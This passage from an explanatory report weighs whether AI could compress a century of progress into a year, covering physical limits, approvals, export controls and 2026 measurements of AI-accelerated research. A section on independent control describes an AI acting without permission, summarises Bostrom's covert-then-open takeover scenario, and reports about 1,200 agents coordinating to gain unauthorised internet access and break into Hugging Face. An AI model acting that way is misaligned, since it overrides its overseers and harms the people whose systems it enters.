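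The first machine would also be extremely small. Growing from a trillionth of a gram to one tonne takes about 60 doublings, which would take two months at one doubling a day or more than a year at one a week. An AI trying to fit a century of progress into a year would have to invent the machine first, and there is no well-supported published estimate of how long that would take. Molecular manufacturing is therefore a reason not to call a hundredfold increase impossible, but it helps very little in estimating how likely one is.

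### Materials, chips and slow equipment

Minerals in general look like a fairly weak limit over the first few doublings. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its cost would have a modest effect. Binder estimates that as copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines moved to poorer deposits, they might need two or three times as much equipment per tonne, but that the economy's growth rate would barely change.

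Making the equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. Switching to solar or nuclear power with the technology expected by 2030 would give a doubling time of about a year and a half. Binder's faster solar design would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium at about 100 terawatts, or five to six times the world's current power use. Seawater could supply more iodine, and other designs might avoid caesium.

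A few jobs that robots couldn't do would hinder a hundredfold increase in production more than a doubling. Binder reckons that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. A hundredfold increase would require machines to do at least 99% of the work.

Binder thinks chips, robots and vehicles might be harder to multiply than power because their supply chains are long and complicated. AI chips already show how quickly output grows when companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on expansion. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes five years. Growth was faster in 2023, at about sixfold. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026),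 in *The Epoch Brief*, mention signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

Growth is faster by other measures. According to Epoch AI, the record size for an AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew much faster than raw computing power, which rose 2.6-fold. In a single quarter, Broadcom, which makes chips for Google, doubled the computing power it shipped (Somala and You, 2026, *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*). The number of chips rose by about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from better chips.

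One company can double in three months partly by getting a larger share of its suppliers' output, but the whole industry can't. Shortages are often in parts few people think about. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, advanced packaging and high-speed memory limited AI chip production in 2025, rather than the chips' main processors. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) still treat memory as the limit in their projection for 2025 to 2027, and add that data centre construction could delay the use of existing chips.

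The lithography machines that print the smallest features on chips may be the slowest equipment to improve. Ord estimates that designing a successor takes human engineers decades, though AI could presumably do much of the design faster. It could also make more of the present machines while it worked on the next ones. But if designing and testing a successor takes people 20 years, an AI would have to work 20 times as fast to finish in a year, which would leave no time that year to build the factories that use the new machines.

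## Laws, approvals and human decisions

Officials have to approve a new chip factory's site, power connection and chemicals, and in some places residents can vote against the whole project. The resulting delays are institutional limits, which exist because people require these approvals. People could agree to remove them, unlike physical limits such as the time concrete takes to set. Other institutional limits include drug approval, safety testing, government procurement and export licences.

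Many delays, including those in drug trials, are a mixture of the two. A footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a delay that was almost purely institutional. In 2020, a key US meeting on authorising the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the companies announced their final trial results. One possible reason is that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. If technology were advancing 100 times as fast as usual, about four years of ordinary progress would happen in those 15 days.

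Institutional limits can matter more than physical ones. Suppose permits for a factory take a year and construction then takes six months. Instant construction would make the project 1.5 times as fast, while abolishing the permits would make it three times as fast.

Technical forecasts often leave these limits out. Genewein and colleagues say in a footnote that legal and regulatory constraints will "matter greatly", but exclude them from their report. Chan and colleagues mention regulatory compliance as one reason even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much.

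### AI as a normal technology

The best-known case for institutions setting the pace is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they don't mean unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They mean that AI will probably transform the economy over decades, as those technologies did. They distinguish four steps:

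- **Invention** is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models.
- **Innovation** turns those methods into products.
- **Adoption** is the decision by a person or firm to use a product.
- **Diffusion** is the wider process through which use spreads. It may require changes to organisations, social norms and laws.

Each step has its own speed limits, so a sudden advance in invention need not cause a sudden change in the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is true no matter how fast AI methods improve.

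Their evidence for slow diffusion includes about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, for example to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these systems still rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old. One major reason is that complicated models are hard to test for every situation that might arise. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

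Their historical example is electricity, whose effect on productivity took nearly 40 years to appear in the statistics after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

An AI with its own factories could avoid much of that delay, because it could design new buildings around new machines and would have few workers to retrain. Slow diffusion also matters less if the aim is to produce a century's worth of working inventions, not to get them widely used. But some of the limits the essay describes apply before an invention works. New knowledge about medicine or economic policy often requires experiments on people, and Narayanan and Kapoor think societies probably won't, and shouldn't, allow such experiments to expand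 rapidly.

### Replies and later statements

The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked only at the most cautious users, while the project expects the most aggressive users to set the pace. Hospitals may take years to approve a prediction tool, but 76% of doctors in one study already used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. In another study, use of AI among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

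These figures show that people adopt AI quickly when they don't need anyone's permission. They are much weaker evidence that a regulator would approve a drug faster, or that a town would accept a factory. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that AI faces more barriers in industry, especially where companies have to build robots and refit factories.

The two sides also disagree about self-driving cars. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that the cars took over two decades to develop because safety limited how far developers could expand each round of testing. The AI Futures Project replies that a teenager can learn to drive in a few months, so an AI that learned as efficiently from experience would need far less testing.

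Regulators want proof that a self-driving car is safe. American roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To be 95% confident that a new system was no worse, its developer would need about 250 million miles without a death, however quickly the system had learned to drive. Ten thousand cars driving 250 miles a day could cover that distance in 100 days, if a regulator allowed so many unproven cars on the road.

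*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk, sets out what writers from both camps agree on. They expect AI to behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. They also agree that the results would not be normal if people developed and deployed such systems within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, consider that timeline unlikely because they think strong AGI would itself have to learn from slow contact with the real world. A footnote repeats their earlier admission that their whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

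Narayanan (2026) kept that condition in *What will be left for us to work on?*. He told a machine-learning conference in July that the framework was correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurred, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. The framework is therefore a weak argument against someone who assumes that a superintelligence already exists and asks what it could do in a year.

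The latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a new research organisation in November. In it, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) treat the limits as something people can change. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, and they say AI executives who predict a compressed century often ignore this. (The criticism doesn't quite fit Amodei, whose essay they link to, since he lists human constraints among the limits on AI.) But they also criticise people who point out that clinical trials are slow and stop there. They want to know whether drug testing could be faster, for instance by replacing some of it with computer simulation, and how regulators would have to change.

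### Voters and export licences

Institutional limits can also get stricter as AI expands. On November 3, 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres in 10 states, by CNBC's count. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026) reports that the data centres lost almost everywhere. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (November 2026) lists utility bills, water use and air pollution as the opponents' reasons.

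The measures restrict construction in different ways, and a company that loses a vote in one town can often build in another, so forty-one local votes can't stop a national expansion. But those votes concern construction at today's rate, and expanding industry a hundredfold within a year would require the consent of far more places.

Export controls are different because they are often meant to cause delay. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. One developer, Moonshot, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses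 this access entirely, according to The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026).

That forecast comes from unnamed sources, and a licence requirement is not a complete ban. But if the forecast is right, the law would double what Ord calls the generation time, and Moonshot could complete the feedback loop at most once a year. The rule would not necessarily slow the leading companies. A May 2026 essay in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, describes chip controls as a modest measure that does little to keep dangerous abilities from spreading, because rival states can match the leading systems within months.

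### What independent control would change

An AI could escape some of these delays if its owners gave it authority over its own sites, if a government waived the rules, or if it acted without permission. Each of these would remove different delays.

| Delay | Owners give the AI authority | The government also waives its rules | The AI acts without permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company approvals and purchasing | Mostly gone within its own sites | Mostly gone within its own sites | Gone, unless staff intervene |
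| Building permits and local votes | Remain | Gone, unless courts intervene | Gone, but people may resist |
| Other countries' export licences | Remain | Remain | Suppliers may still refuse to sell |
| Legal approval of a drug | Remains | Gone or much shorter | Gone, but doctors may refuse to use it |
| Observing effects in people | Remains | Remains | Remains |

**Authority from owners.** Owners could save a lot of time, without giving up oversight, by not requiring a person to approve each action an AI takes. If somebody took a day to approve each 20-hour chemical reaction, a laboratory that ran them one after another would complete about 200 a year instead of 440. Narayanan and Kapoor reject approval of every action because they think the person would either approve everything without checking or make the company lose to a less careful competitor. They prefer audits, live monitoring and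 automatic shutdowns when a system crosses a safety threshold, which let work continue while people watch it.

Companies might still be reluctant to delegate much to AIs. The self-driving company Cruise expanded more aggressively than its competitor Waymo, had worse safety results and lost its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor think losing the licence was a big part of why Cruise fell behind. In a joint statement, they and the *AI 2027* team say that current AIs should not have autonomous control over critical systems, including data centres and technology companies. The *AI 2027* team adds that handing over important decisions might make sense later, once there is rigorous evidence that the AIs are safe.

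**Government waivers.** A government would be most likely to waive its rules if it feared losing a war or falling behind economically. Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could turn a small lead in military research into a decisive one, and that rivals might act first, or threaten to, to prevent this. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* explicitly excludes military AI, so it doesn't address this case. The AI Futures Project considers AI companies, governments and armed forces the most important early users. It also expects superintelligent AI to help companies persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape.

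Competition doesn't remove every obstacle. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an online essay, criticizes people for mentioning "competitive pressures" and then ignoring the court cases, legal compliance and political opposition that new systems would still face. Governments may also add checks. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that Congress designate certain high-risk uses of AI that the executive branch could not begin without congressional approval.

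One permissive country could produce new inventions even if every other country refused to use them. But it would probably still need foreign equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, so another country that waived its own rules would still depend on a Dutch export licence to get them.

**Action without permission.** In the takeover scenario in Bostrom's 2014 book, an AI prepares in secret, then acts openly once people can no longer stop it. During the secret phase, it would still face most of the delays in heavy industry, because people would notice a vast expansion of mines and factories. In the open phase, it could ignore permits, patents and the rules that protect patients in trials. It would still have to wait to see how a treatment affected people, and anyone who could withhold electricity, materials or labour might slow it down.

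AI systems have already exceeded their permissions on a much smaller scale. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete security tests separately, but coordinated, gained unauthorised internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This shows that withholding permission does not reliably limit what AI does with software. It is much weaker evidence about what AI could do without permission in laboratories and factories, where it would also need machines and materials.

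### Whether the delays are worth having

Some people see these delays mainly as obstacles to large benefits. If a new drug would save 100,000 lives a year, then during a 15-day wait for a meeting, about 4,100 people would die whom the drug could have saved. *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), from the technology think tank ITIF, criticises the idea that governments should restrict a technology until its developers prove it safe. ITIF accepts this principle for nuclear power, where a mistake could be catastrophic, but argues that in most fields it does more harm than good. Kapoor and colleagues similarly object to people who resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers.

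Others value the time to notice mistakes. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is a tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant the doctor had spotted the sepsis first. Regulators who relied on the internal tests to save time would have approved a tool that didn't work.

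MacAskill and Moorhouse worry more about political decisions. They calculate that President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum if the Cuban missile crisis had happened ten times as fast, and two minutes if it had happened a hundred times as fast. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that they would probably have chosen a much riskier course if they had needed to decide within 24 hours.

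Regular political schedules would also cover far more change. If progress were 100 times faster, an American president's four-year term would include 400 years of progress at the ordinary rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI advisers could help, but not enough for decisions always to keep up. They recommend removing bureaucracy that makes it unnecessarily hard for governments to use advanced AI, and they don't conclude that fast progress would be worse than slow progress.

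Much of the disagreement depends on whether people can undo a mistake. A regulator can withdraw a bad drug, although that doesn't help the patients it has already harmed, but nobody can recall an engineered virus once it is spreading. Chan and colleagues point out that AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses copy themselves, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them one dose at a time. Waiving the same rules for both could therefore increase the threat more than it strengthens the defence.

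The value of a delay also depends on what people learn while they wait. Following patients for a year produces evidence about a drug, and a notice period gives outsiders a chance to find errors in an application. Nobody learns anything while a finished application sits in a queue for six months, so a government could process it faster with little loss of safety. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare their policies before an intelligence explosion and activate them as evidence emerges, because normal policymaking would be too slow once the explosion had begun.

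## How much AI has sped up research so far

Governments that wait for evidence of an intelligence explosion need to know what to measure. Reports about AI's effect on research often confuse three quantities:

- **Share of work** is how much of a job AI does, such as the percentage of a company's code that it writes.
- **Time saved** is how much sooner researchers finish the same work with AI than without it.
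- **Rate of progress** is how fast a field advances compared with an earlier period. This is the only one that gives a speed-up factor.

AI can do a very large share of the work without speeding up research much. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Suppose a researcher used to spend half the week coding, and AI now does 80% of that instantly. The week's work takes 60% as long, so the researcher is 1.7 times as fast. But if checking the AI's code takes all the hours it saved, the researcher is no faster. A more informative measure is the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

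Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used growth in code output to estimate how much AI had sped up research. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helped only with coding. In a standard economic model, their output then rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Research also needs computing power. If labour has a weight of 0.55 and computing power 0.45, research as a whole becomes only about 1.8 times as fast.

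Even that may be too high, because AI can write more lines than a job needs. In an early-2025 trial by METR, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as much code per task when they could use AI, although the estimate was very uncertain. Correcting for this would reduce Kwa's final figure to about 1.5. But AI probably helps with some work besides coding, which would raise the figure. Kwa says some colleagues at METR disagree with the modelling.

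Researchers' own impressions are even less reliable. Developers using early-2025 tools in a METR study thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had actually slowed them down by about 20%. METR later found that it could not repeat the trial because developers were too reluctant to work without AI. In a March 2026 survey of Anthropic staff, the median answer was that AI had multiplied output by four. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that, taken literally, this would make AI as useful as giving every technical employee four hours for each hour they now work, including time for meetings and thinking. The author considers this very unlikely. METR (2026) also criticised the survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and wording, and for counting a missing answer as a "no".

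### Mathematics

Mathematicians wait less for experiments than almost any other researchers, so large speed-ups should appear in their field early.

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. It proved that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) found the proof in 88 hours. Their combined 880,000 hours amount to about a century of continuous work, but they produced one theorem, which is far less than a century of progress in mathematics.

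The speed-up factor depends on how long people would have taken. Since 88 hours is about a hundredth of a year, the factor is roughly 100 for each year they would have needed, or 1,000 for ten years. But the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster was already working on the subject with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and says OpenAI took up their method after hearing about it. OpenAI denies having seen their work. On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that blowup can happen with no outside force, as Terence Tao explains in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (November 2026). If they would have solved the prize problem within six months of OpenAI's start, the factor falls to about 50, and the comparison is between two groups that both used AI.

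A single famous problem is also a biased sample, because people hear more about successes than failures. OpenAI's October 6 release is more informative because the number of attempts is known. An unreleased model worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). It produced 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of them, or about 9%.

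AI probably sped up work on many of those 372 problems enormously. But if a mathematician had to solve all 4,000 one after another, and each used to take equally long, Amdahl's law implies that getting 9% of them instantly would make the whole job only 1.1 times as fast. Most mathematics isn't one long chain, so the speed-up for the field is much more than 1.1, though much less than the speed-up on the solved problems alone.

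The release also drew on a backlog of problems from many years. A new model can solve all the problems within its ability at once, but further solutions then require new problems or a more capable model. Measuring a lasting rate would require another count after a year.

People still have to check much of the output. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can verify, and nearly 400 did not, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. A 100-fold speedup is easy to believe for particular theorems, and mathematics as a whole may well be advancing several times as fast as before, but nobody has measured the overall speedup.

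### AI research at three companies

The best measurements come from AI research, which needs computing power as well as thought but very little from the physical world.

METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, with access to the company's internal data, and held about fifteen interviews.

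The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

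METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. This matches Kwa's figure, though both are so uncertain that the agreement may be luck. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reported that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

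Outsiders can't check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

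That small difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling that AI plausibly caused. Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. On November 10 Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

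The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's scores started rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which learn through large-scale trial and error to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up in a similar way until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic simply benefited from the same training method a year later. Nobody credited AI assistants for OpenAI's acceleration, since the assistants weren't yet good enough.

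This would also explain why the figure for all developers is only 1.4. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, and it saw internal data that nostalgebraist did not. Its judgement that AI caused most of the acceleration therefore deserves some weight, but the public figures alone can't establish it.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

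At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the laboratory, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International. The remark seems to contradict the October report, but both could be true. Because ideas get harder to find, progress might have slowed without AI. AI could then contribute a great deal to each new model while the index kept rising at the same rate. Things may also have changed between October and late November, or Kavukcuoglu may have been more enthusiastic in an interview than the data justified.

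OpenAI has published pretraining loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of its own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text before it gets any further training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast.

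Nobody knows how much a given fall in loss improves research ability, so it doesn't follow that AI became useful seven times as fast. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by publishing the company's own loss curve. He explained that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems.

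The loss figures break sharply with the earlier trend, but broader indices of capability do not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes an explanation that METR offered in December as a hypothesis. Models may differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, which matters for solving a problem but not for predicting the next word.

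Part of the fall may also come from OpenAI catching up on delayed progress. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) proposes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem around March 2026. The gains from two years of ordinary human research would then have arrived at once, with plenty of unused computing power to exploit them. If so, the seven-fold rate would not last. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but treats it as the default explanation unless another proves better.

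The three companies' results are therefore hard to compare:

| Company | Measure | Earlier period | Change in the rate of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Combined test scores | March 2024 to October 2025 | About 1.9 times as fast |
| Google DeepMind | Internal capability index | Earlier trend | No significant change |
| OpenAI | Prediction of its own code | 2022 to early 2026 | About 7 times as fast |

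Some of the difference may be real, since some companies may use AI better than others. But a company can also seem to have sped up because its earlier period was unusually slow. Nostalgebraist suspects this of Anthropic, and gw suspects it of OpenAI.

Most of these measures also favour work that a computer can grade. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in AI capabilities, and the three measures that showed one mostly covered programming and mathematics. Progress may have been slower on tasks that nobody can grade straight away, such as choosing a research question.

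### Ordinary research work and laboratory science

Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) describes a test closer to a researcher's job. Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

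GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The two are roughly tied on Epoch AI's benchmark index, so the index did not capture a difference that mattered in practice. METR's estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the same index, which is a reason to be cautious about it. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and have trouble picking out the main findings. They also chose their own output over better human work.

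A score of 82% can still leave a person with more than 18% of the work, because someone who doesn't know where the mistakes are has to check everything. If checking and repairing a report takes half as long as writing it, the person becomes only twice as fast, even if the AI wrote nearly all of it.

*AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half of them used AI every day. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week.

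Saving seven hours in a 40-hour week makes a scientist about 1.2 times as fast. If every scientist gained that much, progress would be about 1.15 times as fast, using MacAskill and Moorhouse's exponent of 0.75 to account for duplicated work. Even this estimate assumes that the scientists judged their time savings correctly and that equipment kept up with the faster work.

The equipment apparently did not keep up. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages, such as testing. If a scientist thinks of twice as many experiments but can run no more than before, the main result is a longer list, though being able to choose the best ones from it has some benefit. Automated laboratories may eventually reduce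 the backlog.

The survey doesn't separate biologists waiting for cells to grow from physicists waiting for computer time, and it can't show how much faster discovery became. But its results fit Kelly's argument about waiting for experiments much better than they fit a general explosion of technology.

### What a factor of two supports

The measurements support some of the earlier arguments about the feedback loop in AI research. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) splits the loop into three links: more capable AI supplies more research labour, the extra labour increases total research effort, and the extra effort makes AI more capable. Davidson thinks METR's results show that the first link is much stronger than he had believed.

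He changed his mind much less about computing power. Progress at Anthropic roughly doubled although training compute grew no faster than before, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour is almost useless without extra chips. The doubling doesn't test the more moderate view that a shortage of chips would cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

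Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion is now more likely but "far from inevitable". The results alone can't show whether *r* is above 1, because a single rise in the pace might be the start of a continuing acceleration or a step up to a new steady rate. Nor do they show the minimum generation time.

The results also support the case for a gradual takeoff, because AI has begun to speed up AI research while people still supervise most of the work. This is consistent with Christiano's argument. But the size of the speed-up surprised some people who study it closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

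Some forecasters now expect advanced AI much sooner than they did before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the contributors from the AI Futures Project predict that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the contributor with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance that such AI would arrive before 2029. The contributors now also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

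Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one company, Anthropic. The forecast is therefore not independent support for METR's finding, and it would be weaker if much of Anthropic's acceleration had another cause. It also covers only what AI will be able to do, not how fast laboratories and factories would respond.

Reaching 100 times the normal pace takes 6.6 doublings, and Anthropic has achieved about one. If the pace kept doubling every year, it would reach 100 times normal in five to six more years. But a single doubling isn't enough to work out how often the pace doubles, and the pace would first have to pass 30 times normal, which Davidson and Houlden nearly rule out for AI software.

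The rest of technology is much further behind. If ten fields matter equally, and AI research goes twice as fast as before while the other nine go 1.15 times as fast, the average speed-up is about 1.24 times. AI research would have to go about 990 times as fast to raise that average to 100 by itself, and the other nine fields would still make little more than a year's progress in a year.

Faster AI research would help other fields indirectly by giving them better AI sooner. That strengthens the premises that AI can do the thinking and that there can be a great many AI researchers. It provides very little evidence about whether those researchers could do the physical work without waiting, because Anthropic's models improved without anyone having to grow a cell culture, follow a patient or build a new kind of factory.
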